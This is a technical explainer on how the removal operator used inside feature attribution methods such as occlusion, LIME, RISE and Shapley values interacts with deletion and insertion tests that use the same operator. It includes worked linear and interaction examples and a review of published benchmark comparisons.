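# Using the same removal operator to produce attribution maps and to test them

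## What is a removal operator, and where do attribution and evaluation use one?

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how important each feature of the input (a pixel, a patch of pixels, a word) is to the output. For example, it can score how much each part of a photograph matters to the probability that an image classifier gives to the label "dog". For images, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap. People use these maps to debug models. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, mention a skin cancer detector that may work by spotting surgical markings, which a good explanation would reveal.

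A heatmap can look sensible and still be wrong about the model. We can't check it against a known correct answer, because the model's actual reasoning is what the map should reveal. Researchers commonly use a removal test instead, in which they remove the features that the attribution method ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. But many attribution methods also compute their scores by removing features and measuring the output, so the method and its test can use the same operation. How much this matters depends on what "removing" a feature means, and for most models it can't mean literally taking the feature away.

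### Filling the hole

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) uses a photograph of a dog in its owner's arms. The obvious way to test whether a classifier relies on the human when it labels the picture is to remove the human and run the classifier again. But a typical classifier takes a fixed grid of numbers, say 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, and all 150,528 values must be filled in. No value can mark a pixel as missing, because even zero is a colour. A convolutional network, the type of image model used in most of this literature, slides small filters across the whole grid and cannot skip a missing region.

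So the experimenter has to write something into the hole, and the rule for what to write is the removal operator. (Papers also call it the baseline, the imputer, the masking scheme or the occlusion strategy.) Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, write it as a function $\Pi(x, U)$, which takes an input $x$ and a set $U$ of features and returns a copy of $x$ with new values at $U$. These are the common choices:

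- Zero or grey: every removed pixel gets the same constant. Which colour a zero stands for depends on the preprocessing. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained their network on zero-centred images, so for that network a zero input is the average training image and not a black one.
- Dataset mean: the fill is the average over the training data, per colour channel for images or per column for tables.
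- Blur: a smoothed copy of the region takes its place. Fine detail goes, but large smooth objects such as mountains survive, as Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, point out.
- Added noise: random numbers go on top of the original pixel values, which remain in the sum.
- A patch from another training image: Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, include this option, which puts natural image content from an unrelated scene into the hole.
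- Inpainting: an algorithm extends the surrounding pixels into the hole, or a generative model paints something plausible there. This can put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, Picard and colleagues note, a generative model will replace the snow with more snow.
- Deleting or masking a word: the experimenter cuts the word out and closes the gap, or swaps in a placeholder, an all-zero word vector, or another language model's guess at the missing word.

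Jain and colleagues see no clear justification for treating any of the simple image fills as true absence, and a model's output on the altered images may be unreliable. Covert and colleagues offer a minimal standard, which is that a feature has been removed only if the output no longer depends on its original value. Constant fills meet this standard, but blur does not, and by the same reasoning neither does added noise.

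Some models can process an input with parts missing. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and treats them as a set of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens of the unwanted region. They also consider words easy to remove, but Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, count words alongside pixels as things one cannot truly omit. One can delete a word, but this may leave a sentence that nobody would write.

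### The operator inside attribution methods

Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, let $f(x)$ be the output under study, and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in $S$ keep their original values:

$$v(S) = f(\Pi(x, N \setminus S)).$$

Then $v(N)$ is the output on the intact input, and $v(\emptyset)$ is the output when every feature is replaced by fill. Covert and colleagues fitted 26 published methods into a scheme of this kind. Each method consists of a way to remove features, a choice of which model behaviour to measure, and a way to summarise the results, most often as one score per feature.

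Occlusion is the simplest method. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* introduced it in 2013, covering one part of the image at a time with a grey square and monitoring the classifier's output. The score of patch $i$ is the drop in output when that patch is covered, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which cuts the image into superpixels (contiguous patches of similar pixels), greys out random subsets of them, and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, with more weight on samples close to the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) also hides random parts of the image, but it scores a pixel by the average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible, $\mathbb{E}[v(S) \mid i \in S]$.

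Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The score of a feature is its average contribution when it joins a subset of the others:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right].$$

The formula is unique given certain axioms, but it doesn't specify how to compute $v$, so each removal operator yields its own Shapley values. SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), averages the model's output over values that the missing features might take given the ones present. A common shortcut is to draw those values from the dataset without conditioning on the features present.

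In all four, the operator can be replaced without changing the rest of the method. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) demonstrates this with a variant of LIME that changes only the fill, from grey to synthesized image content.

Removal is less obvious in gradient-based methods. Plain saliency, from Simonyan and colleagues, is the size of the slope $|\partial f / \partial x_i|$ at the image itself. It measures the effect of an infinitesimal change to a pixel, with nothing removed or replaced, so it has no removal operator. Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial f / \partial x_i$, implicitly removes a pixel by setting it to zero, because the product is what the output would lose if $x_i$ went to zero and the slope stayed constant on the way. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) give the exact relationship to occlusion in *Towards better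 understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. Occluding one feature with a zero fill gives $x_i$ times the average slope between zero and $x_i$, while gradient times input uses the slope at $x_i$.

Integrated gradients makes the fill explicit. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a reference input $x'$, a black image or an all-zero set of word vectors, and add up slopes along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$:

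$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

The integrated gradients scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. Each score is multiplied by the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so a pixel that already has the reference colour scores zero, however much the model relied on it. With a black reference, for example, black pixels always score zero.

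### The operator inside the tests

A removal test needs only the ranking that a method produces. Let $T_k$ be the $k$ top-ranked features. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the output as features disappear from most to least important, and the insertion score is the area as they return, in the same order, to an emptied input. As averages over equal steps:

$$\text{Del} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=0}^{d} v(N \setminus T_k), \qquad \text{Ins} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=0}^{d} v(T_k).$$

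A good ranking should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. These scores use the same function $v$ as the attribution methods, and they also require choosing a $\Pi$.

Suppose an image has three patches and the model's output on the intact image is 0.9. Removing the patches one at a time, highest-ranked first, lowers the output to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.1. The deletion score is the mean of these four outputs, 0.375. Insertion starts from the emptied image, where the output is 0.1. Restoring the patches in the same order raises the output to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.9, so the insertion score, again the mean of the four outputs, is 0.6.

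Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the usual measures for text, record the same curves as distances from the original output. In the form Zhou and Shah give them,

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \left[ f(x) - v(N \setminus T_k) \right], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{d+1} \sum_{k=0}^{d} \left[ f(x) - v(T_k) \right].$$

With the same operator, comprehensiveness is $f(x) - \text{Del}$ and should be high, and sufficiency is $f(x) - \text{Ins}$ and should be low. In the three-patch example, comprehensiveness is 0.525 and sufficiency is 0.3.

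Blücher and colleagues describe the tests by removal order instead. Most-influential-first removal is the deletion test, where a lower area is better. Least-influential-first removal starts from the bottom of the ranking, and a higher area is better. (One equation in their paper swaps these two directions, but their diagram is correct.) With a fixed operator, least-influential-first removal produces the same inputs as insertion in reverse order, so the two areas are equal.

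Both need to be compared with a random-order score, the area when features are taken in random order, because removing any feature tends to hurt the output. On movie-review sentences, Zhou and Shah measured a comprehensiveness of 0.218 for random rankings and 0.682 for LIME, so random rankings reached about a third of LIME's score.

Two papers can both report "insertion" but run different tests, because the name does not specify the removal operator. Petsiuk and colleagues, who introduced deletion and insertion under those names, start insertion from a blurred copy of the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) starts it from a black image. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which describes both metrics as widely used, refers to a blank reference image.

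### What can match

An attribution method and a test have matched operators when they remove features by the same rule. This may favour that method in comparisons with others. The match can be partial, because removal involves more than the choice of a replacement colour.

The fill value is the most visible part of a removal operator. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, with eight different fill colours and compared the top-ranked patches for each pair of colours. The explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. A test that uses a black fill is therefore closer to the black-fill version of LIME than to the other seven.

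Patch size and shape matter too. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey squares of several sizes over one image, the map focused on the main subject only with the larger squares. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports a related effect in evaluation, where sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps do better on insertion. Even with the same fill value, a method that hides large blocks and a test that removes scattered pixels can give the model very different images.

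Attribution methods and deletion tests also differ in how many features they remove at once. Zhou and Shah give the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Removing any one adjective leaves a sentiment classifier with two others, so occlusion, which only removes one at a time, may give each almost no credit, even though removing all three would take away the support for the prediction. Shapley values give every subset size equal weight. A deletion test also covers every size, from one feature to all of them, but only removes features in the order of the ranking. With a black reference, integrated gradients uses the same fill as a black deletion test, but the inputs along its path are dimmed versions of the whole image, never images with some parts missing.

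These aspects probably do not matter equally. Blücher and colleagues varied each one on image classifiers and recorded how much the random-order score changed. The typical spread was 0.188 for the fill, 0.074 for the number of patches in the segmentation and 0.037 for their shape. These figures measure how strongly removal affects the model, not how much a method benefits when attribution and evaluation use the same operator, but they suggest looking at the fill first.

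### RISE against its own tests

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the attribution method RISE and the deletion and insertion tests in the same paper. RISE multiplies the image by a mask, dimming hidden pixels down to zero. The deletion test's algorithm, given in the appendix, sets pixels to zero one batch at a time. The main text describes a constant grey level instead, but the two descriptions agree if the network expects zero-centred images. RISE and the deletion test therefore use the same fill value, while the insertion test differs because it starts from a blurred copy of the image.

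The insertion test uses a blurred canvas and the deletion test uses a constant, for reasons unrelated to RISE. Pasting pixels onto a plain canvas creates sharp outlines, so the classifier might mistake an oval region for a balloon. Blurring the canvas reduces this problem, and it raised the insertion scores of all methods. Deletion uses a constant because blurring a small region hardly affects a good classifier, which infers the missing detail from the surroundings.

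RISE and the deletion test differ in the other respects. Each RISE mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid whose cells are each switched on or off with equal probability. The algorithm enlarges the grid smoothly to cover the 224 × 224 image and shifts it by a random offset. This hides around half the image behind soft-edged blobs built from cells about 32 pixels wide. The deletion test removes pixels completely, in ranked order, until the whole image is gone. But the large cells in the RISE masks make the heatmap smooth, so neighbouring pixels have similar ranks and the test tends to remove them together. The removed areas therefore likely differ less in shape than you would expect from the two procedures.

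The methods here were scored using ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Grad-CAM is the only one that reads the network's internal activations and gradients, and it removes nothing.

| Method | Fill in the method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | zero | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | grey | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | none | 0.123 | 0.677 |
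| Occlusion, 64 × 64 window | zero | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE scores best on deletion, where its fill matches the test's, but also on insertion, where it does not. Occlusion, which Covert and colleagues also class as a zero-fill method, scores worst on both, so a matching fill is clearly not enough to score best. *Making Sense of Dependence* attributes RISE's strength on insertion to how spread out its maps are, which would be an effect of patch size. The zero fill may still have helped RISE on deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues reported each test with only one operator, so their scores cannot separate the effect of a better map from that of a matching fill.

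## Why does a method that shares the test's removal operator score well?

The effect of a matching fill is unclear from published scores like RISE's, but for very simple tests and models we can derive which attribution method must score best. It is usually occlusion with the test's own removal operator.

### A deletion test with one word

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, start from a deletion test that removes the top-ranked k percent of the words in a text. Now shrink the k percent to a single word, and let "remove" mean "delete". The test then measures the fall in output when the method's top-ranked word goes, which is that word's occlusion score. (Papers on text usually call occlusion leave-one-out.)

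Suppose a classifier labels the review "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with probability 0.9. Deleting "tedious" lowers the probability to 0.3, and deleting "sometimes" lowers it to 0.85. A method that ranks "tedious" first therefore scores 0.6 on the test, and one that ranks "sometimes" first scores 0.05. These are also the two words' leave-one-out scores, so no method can beat leave-one-out here, and a method can equal it only by ranking the same word, or a tied one, first.

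When the test removes several words at once, it is still a kind of attribution method, but it scores the whole group by how much the model's output falls without them. Ju and colleagues conclude that these tests measure the similarity between two attribution methods instead of faithfulness to the model. They expected a method to score better the more its removal operator resembled the test's. On a movie-review classifier, they could make any of three methods score highest by changing only the test's operator. They advise against using removal tests for quantitative comparison because nobody can show that one particular operator is the faithful one.

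The claim about similarity follows from the definitions, at least for one word, but the claim about faithfulness goes further than the argument supports. The fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is a fact about the classifier, so a method that predicts such falls does capture something about the classifier. But there are many such facts. Deleting a word can have a very different effect from swapping it for a plausible alternative, and the test's designer decides which effect counts.

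A matched method also misses whatever the test misses. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) studied input marginalization, a version of leave-one-out that replaces the removed word with suggestions from BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, and averages the classifier's output over the suggestions. In one example, the input contains the sentence "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff." When "hot" is removed, BERT suggests "hot" with probability 0.9997. The replacement is almost always the original word, so the output hardly changes, and "hot" scores close to zero however much the classifier relies on it. Pham and colleagues randomized the classifier's weights three times, and the score stayed near zero each time.

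A deletion test that fills each gap with BERT's top suggestion also puts "hot" back, so unlike a test that deletes the word outright, it cannot penalise input marginalization for ranking the word too low. Pham and colleagues found that input marginalization did best on the test that fills gaps with BERT's suggestions, while leave-one-out did best on the test that deletes words outright.

### Metrics with a guaranteed winner

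Zhou and Shah turn the one-word argument into a theorem. In their terms, an attribution solves a metric on a given input if no other attribution gets a better value there. They show that occlusion solves two published metrics:

- Decision flip rate: how often removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted label.
- Deletion rank correlation: the tester removes each word separately, records the falls in output, and computes the Spearman correlation between the falls and the attribution scores. This is 1 when the two put the words in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

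Occlusion scores each word by how far the predicted label's probability falls when the word is removed. The test measures the same falls, so the rank correlation is between a list and itself and equals 1, the maximum. Occlusion also scores well on the flip rate because removing its top-scoring word lowers that probability the most, which makes a flip most likely.

With two classes the second half is exact. The label flips when its probability drops below one half, so if any single removal flips it, the removal with the largest fall does. With three or more classes it can fail. Say the probabilities start at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Removing one word changes them to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the label stays. Removing another changes them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20, which is a smaller fall for the first class but flips the label. Zhou and Shah ran their experiment on a sentiment classifier with two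 classes, so there the theorem holds in full:

| Method | Deletion rank correlation | Decision flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 1.000 | 26.4% |
| LIME | 0.527 | 25.5% |
| SHAP | 0.369 | 23.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.369 | 16.9% |
| Gradient | 0.162 | 10.5% |
| Random | 0.004 | 3.4% |

The theorem guarantees that occlusion wins on both metrics, but not by how much. Occlusion's margin is very large on one and less than a percentage point on the other, where LIME's top word flips the label almost as often. Occlusion's score of 1.000 also doesn't show whether it is a good explanation, because it would get that score on any classifier, including an untrained one.

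Zhou and Shah then generalise this to what they call a definition-evaluation duality. Every metric defines an attribution method, namely whichever scores maximise the metric (they approximate these with a search). And every attribution method defines a metric that it wins. If $d(x)$ is the method's output and $e$ is the attribution under test, take

$$m(x, e) = -\lVert e - d(x) \rVert .$$

The method $d$ gets 0 on this metric, and anything that differs from it gets less.

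Deletion rank correlation comes close to ranking methods by how well their scores agree with occlusion's. A high score for occlusion is therefore weak evidence that occlusion is best, just as a benchmark that ranked methods by their distance from LIME would be weak evidence for LIME. The test is less independent than it seems, because the tester obtains the reference by experimenting on the model, which is also how occlusion obtains its scores. Zhou and Shah contrast this with evaluating a classifier's predictions, where the tester holds labels that the classifier has no access to. A removal test uses only the model and the input, and the attribution method has access to both.

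They disagree that removal tests should be abandoned. They argue that if a metric represents the quality of an explanation, one may as well compute the explanation that maximises it. To choose between explanations, they would rather look at practical use, such as whether an explanation helps people get better at finding spurious correlations.

An earlier result covers many more methods at once. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of an attribution $a$ as

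$$\text{Infid}(a) = \mathbb{E}_I \left[ \left( I^\top a - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input, $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the resulting fall in output, and $I^\top a$ is the fall that one would predict from the attribution. Lower is better. The tester has to choose the distribution of $I$, and Yeh and colleagues worked out which attribution is optimal for several choices:

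- If $I$ shifts one feature by a tiny amount, the optimum is the gradient.
- If $I$ sets one feature to zero, it is occlusion.
- If $I$ sets random groups of features to zero, with a particular weighting of the group sizes, it is the Shapley values.
- If $I$ moves the whole input to a fixed reference in one step, any attribution whose scores add up to the total change in output is optimal, and integrated gradients is one of these.

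(In the last three cases the optimal $a$ is a rate per unit of change, so it must be multiplied by each feature's change to give the familiar scores.) Yeh and colleagues present this as a way to unify existing methods and design new ones. For evaluation, it means that the tester's choice of $I$ determines which of these methods will come first.

### The linear case

The one-word argument does not settle what happens in deletion tests that continue until every feature is removed, but we can work out the answer exactly for a linear model. This model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to a constant, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. We know exactly how it works, so any disagreement between tests must come from the tests.

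Let removal replace $x_i$ by $r_i$, which can be a constant or a random value. Removing feature $i$ lowers the expected output by

$$c_i = w_i \left( x_i - \mathbb{E}[r_i] \right).$$

This is the occlusion score of feature $i$ under the test's own operator. It stays the same whichever other features have already gone, provided that the fill for one feature doesn't depend on which others are missing. (Inpainting violates this condition.)

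Removing features in order from the largest $c_i$ to the smallest gives the lowest deletion score. If a feature with a smaller $c$ comes directly before one with a larger $c$, swapping them lowers the curve at a single point, after the first of the two removals, by the difference between the two values. Each such swap lowers the score, and repeating them leads to the sorted order. The same order is best for insertion, because restoring feature $i$ raises the output by the same $c_i$.

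For example, take three features with weights $w = (3, 1, 4)$, input $x = (1, 4, 0.5)$ and $b = 0$. The output on the intact input is $3 + 4 + 2 = 9$. One removal operator sets a feature to zero, a second sets it to its dataset mean, where the means are $(0, 3, 0)$, and a third lowers it by 0.5.

| Operator | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | $c_3$ | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 4 | 2 | A = (2, 1, 3) |
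| Mean | 3 | 1 | 2 | B = (1, 3, 2) |
| Lower by 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | C = (3, 1, 2) |

Running each order through each test gives the following outputs after the first, second and third removal, with their sums:

| Order | Zero | Mean | Lower by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 2 + 0 = **7** | 8 + 5 + 3 = 16 | 8.5 + 7 + 5 = 20.5 |
| B | 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 | 6 + 4 + 3 = **13** | 7.5 + 5.5 + 5 = 18 |
| C | 7 + 4 + 0 = 11 | 7 + 4 + 3 = 14 | 7 + 5.5 + 5 = **17.5** |

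Lower is better, and each operator has a different winner. (To get deletion scores, add the intact output of 9 and divide by four. The zero column becomes 4, 4.75 and 5, and the ranking stays the same.)

Order A is the ranking from gradient times input or from occlusion with a zero fill. Order B is the ranking from occlusion with a mean fill, and order C is the ranking from the plain gradient. The orders differ mostly in the position of feature 2. Its value of 4 is far from zero but close to the mean of 3, so it is first in A and last in B. A and B both describe the model correctly, but they measure contributions from different starting points, while C measures the effect of an equal shift in each feature. On a benchmark that used only the zero column, B and C would appear less faithful than A.

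The attribution method's formula matters much less here than its fill. LIME, RISE and Shapley values also rank a linear model's features by $c_i$ when they use the test's operator, and integrated gradients does too if its reference input is the test's fill. Ancona and colleagues prove a related result for linear models, where all the methods they compare, including occlusion and integrated gradients, give the same attributions.

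Picard and colleagues state two propositions about linear models. According to the first, if the test fills removed features with zeros, then gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE all minimise the deletion score, which agrees with the derivation above. In the second, the test adds random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to each removed feature. For this test, they name two methods that minimise the score: the plain gradient, with its sign, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. Both rank the features from the largest weight to the smallest. A corollary extends both propositions to insertion.

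The second proposition has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 averages 0.5, so it raises a removed feature by 0.5 on average, and $c_i = -w_i / 2$. Removing a feature with a positive weight now pushes the output up. To keep the curve low, a ranking has to start with the smallest weight, which is the reverse of the order in the proposition. In the example, the gradient's order C gives expected outputs of 11, 12.5 and 13, a sum of 36.5, and this is the worst of all six possible orders. The best is A, with 9.5, 11 and 13, a sum of 33.5. The insertion result for this noise needs the same correction. (The printed proof for the zero fill makes the same slip in its last step, but another slip in the coefficients cancels it.)

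The error does not affect the proposition's main point. Under additive noise, the best order depends only on the weights, whereas under a zero fill it depends on $w_i x_i$. If the noise lowers features on average, as in the third column of the example, the gradient gives the best order. If the noise averages zero, every $c_i$ is zero and all orders have the same expected score.

A tester can avoid this tie by measuring the size of the change in output and ignoring its direction. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, do this in a test that adds Gaussian noise to the selected features. Suppose the noise is independent across features, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. For a linear model, the expected absolute change from disturbing a set $S$ is

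$$\sigma \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}} \, \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2},$$

so ranking features by the size of their weight is best for every size of $S$. On a small neural network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues saw the corresponding split, with gradients and SmoothGrad ahead under noise and LIME, SHAP and occlusion among the leaders under zeroing.

Their theory gives a reason to expect such a split beyond linear models. They show that eight attribution methods all fit a linear function to the model, but over different collections of altered inputs, which they call neighbourhoods. LIME, SHAP and occlusion use inputs with some features set to zero, SmoothGrad uses noisy copies of the input, and integrated gradients uses dimmed copies. The inputs that a removal test feeds to the model also form a neighbourhood. When this neighbourhood resembles the method's, the test checks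 the linear function on inputs similar to those used to fit it.

Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. If an explanation fits the model well on one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood on which its largest error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear function. The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because the proof finds an input where the explanation fails and builds the second neighbourhood to include it. That neighbourhood need not correspond to any removal operator that people use. For a linear model the distance is zero, so the theorem rules out nothing. The three orders above still swapped places because a deletion test ranks contributions, which depend on the fill even when the weights are known exactly.

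### Interactions and redundant features

The linear proof relies on each feature having the same effect regardless of which others are present. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) show in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that the result holds for any additive model, in which each feature contributes its own term, even if that term is nonlinear. In such a model, the best order sorts features by the change each causes on its own, which is also its Shapley value. The result still holds if the model passes the additive total through an increasing function, as logistic regression does to produce a probability. The sorted order makes the total as low as possible after every removal, and because the function is increasing, the model's output is also as low as possible.

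Most neural networks are not of this form. For example, a made-up sentiment classifier scores a review that contains "great", "superb" and "cheap". Its output is 0.2, plus 0.6 if at least one of "great" and "superb" is present, plus 0.1 if "cheap" is present, so the intact review gets 0.9. Removing only "great" or only "superb" doesn't lower the output, so occlusion gives both words zero and ranks "cheap" first.

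Removing the words in occlusion's order gives outputs of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1.8. Shapley values give "great" and "superb" 0.3 each and "cheap" 0.1. Removing the words in that order gives outputs of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, which sum to 1.4, the best possible score. Occlusion scored worse even though both methods used exactly the test's operator.

The example also breaks a condition identified in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026). A single ranking can be best at every step only if the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n + 1$. Additive models satisfy this condition. In the review, the best single word to remove is "cheap", but the best pair is "great" and "superb", so any ranking must do worse than the best choice at one or more steps. The deletion score adds up the results from all the steps, and this sum determines which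 shortfalls matter more.

Shapley values are not guaranteed to give the best removal order either, as Hama and colleagues point out. Suppose "must" and "see" add 0.6 only when both are present, "charming" adds 0.2, and the output without any of them is 0.1. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the words in that order gives outputs of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which sum to 0.7. But "see" contributes nothing once "must" is removed, so it is better to remove "charming" second. The outputs are then 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 0.5.

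The second ranking is hard to regard as the better explanation, because it puts "must" first and "see" last although the two words play identical roles. It also scores worse on insertion. Restoring "must", "see" and "charming" in that order gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, while restoring "must", "charming" and "see" gives 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. In a linear model, the same order was best for both tests. When words interact, different rankings can score best on deletion and insertion, even if both tests use the same operator.

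Zhou and Shah's results on real sentences are consistent with this. Occlusion and their comprehensiveness test both delete words, but occlusion scored only 0.509 on it, against 0.682 for LIME, which deletes many words at once and so may detect when two words are redundant. Integrated gradients, which deletes no words, scored 0.525. Ancona and colleagues similarly describe occlusion as better for identifying the role of each feature in isolation and integrated gradients as better for capturing joint effects. They also prove that none of the methods they compare can predict the effect of zeroing every possible group of features by adding up individual scores, unless the model behaves linearly.

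How well the linear result carries over to a network therefore depends on how strongly the network's features interact. Hama and colleagues note that additive models are often nearly as accurate as more complicated ones, and sorting by single-feature changes should then remain close to optimal. There is less reason to expect this for deep image classifiers. Picard and colleagues consider the coupling between method and operator much harder to analyse in these networks, because it is hard to predict how a fill will propagate through the layers. Experiments are therefore needed to measure the size of the advantage there.

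## How large is the advantage in measured comparisons?

An experimenter can measure the advantage by computing one attribution method with several removal operators and grading every version on a set of tests, one for each operator. A version that does well mainly on the test that uses its own operator is benefiting from the match, while one that does well on all the tests has a good operator. Few studies use this crossed design, and the most direct one is in an appendix by Blücher and colleagues.

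### Shapley values under four operators

Blücher and colleagues cut ImageNet photographs into 25 patches each and computed Shapley values for ResNet50's predictions with four removal operators. The operators replaced removed patches with the dataset's mean colour, a patch from a random training image, a single colour sampled from the same photograph, or the output of a classical inpainting algorithm. The researchers then tested each set of Shapley values with all four operators.

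Their main score is the area under the least-influential-first curve minus the area under the most-influential-first curve, so a random ranking gets 0 and higher is better. The table shows how far each version falls short of the matched version on the same test.

| Operator in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training patch | Test: image colour | Test: inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
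| Mean colour | **0** | 0.0652 | 0.0066 | 0.0701 |
| Training patch | 0.0010 | **0** | −0.0015 | 0.0476 |
| Image colour | 0.0106 | 0.0609 | **0** | 0.0621 |
| Inpainting | 0.0435 | 0.0724 | 0.0358 | **0** |

Each column is one test, read from top to bottom. In the last column, for example, Shapley values score 0.0701 lower when computed with the mean colour than with inpainting. A negative number means a mismatched version beat the matched one.

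The one-sided score uses only most-influential-first removal, and measures how far the deletion score falls below the random-order score. The shortfalls are smaller here:

| Operator in the Shapley values | Test: mean colour | Test: training patch | Test: image colour | Test: inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | **0** | 0.0102 | 0.0060 | 0.0111 |
| Training patch | 0.0014 | **0** | 0.0052 | −0.0007 |
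| Image colour | 0.0014 | 0.0112 | **0** | 0.0105 |
| Inpainting | 0.0114 | 0.0147 | 0.0145 | **0** |

The matched version wins in six of the eight columns and loses the other two by 0.0015 and 0.0007. With about 100 images and no error bars, those two are best treated as ties. A mismatch worsens the two-sided score by 0.040 on average and 0.072 at most, and the one-sided score by 0.008 on average and 0.015 at most. These averages isolate the effect of matching quite well, because every operator appears in one matched pair and three mismatched pairs, both as method and as test. An operator that is better in general therefore cannot produce the difference.

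The advantage of using the same operator for the map and the test depends heavily on which two operators are compared. In a linear model, the mean colour and the training patch would give nearly the same Shapley values, because a random training patch has roughly the mean colour on average. On the mean-colour test, the two score within 0.001 of each other. But on the training-patch test, the mean-colour version scores 0.065 worse, so the linear result doesn't hold there. Blücher and colleagues observe that foreign image content confuses the model by contradicting what remains of the original, and a flat colour has no such content.

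The training-patch version also transfers best. Its two-sided score falls short by an average of 0.016 on the three tests it doesn't match, compared with 0.044 to 0.051 for the other three versions.

Even the matched pairs don't match exactly. The Shapley values explain the logarithm of the class probability, while the test records the probability itself. The experimenters also estimated the Shapley values from a sample of patch subsets. The table therefore measures the benefit of sharing only the operator, and a method that also shared the test's output scale might gain more.

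### Is the advantage big enough to change which method wins?

A loss of 0.040 matters only if the scores of competing methods are about that close. The main benchmark in the same paper uses the inpainting test and the two-sided score. A second benchmark fills the removed patches with a diffusion model, a modern image generator. Computing Shapley values with the diffusion model required too much computation, so no method in the second benchmark uses the same removal operator as the test.

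Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score backwards through the network's layers to the pixels, without removing any part of the image. PredDiff, like occlusion, removes one patch at a time from the intact image. ArchAttribute restores one patch at a time to a fully emptied image.

| Method | Inpainting test, two-sided | Diffusion test, one-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, inpainting | 0.47 | – |
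| Shapley values, training patch | – | 0.22 |
| Shapley values, mean colour | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| PredDiff | 0.33 (inpainting) | 0.18 (training patch) |
| Saliency, averaged over noisy copies | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| ArchAttribute | 0.25 (inpainting) | 0.19 (training patch) |
| Saliency | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.23 | 0.10 |

On the inpainting test, Shapley values computed with the mean colour score lower than those computed with any other mismatched operator, but they still beat relevance propagation by 0.05. Blücher and colleagues conclude that the choice of operator does not dominate such benchmarks. The results for PredDiff and ArchAttribute support this conclusion, since both methods use the same operator as the test and still score below relevance propagation.

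But the match accounts for much of the lead that Shapley values have. With the matched operator, they are 0.12 ahead of relevance propagation, and switching to one of the other three operators removes 0.048 to 0.070 of that, or roughly 40 to 60 percent. PredDiff is only 0.02 behind relevance propagation, and its rank would drop without the match if matching helps it as much as it helps Shapley values. This is a guess, because nobody ran PredDiff with a mismatched operator on this test. Integrated gradients may also be at a disadvantage, because it ran only with its default zero reference.

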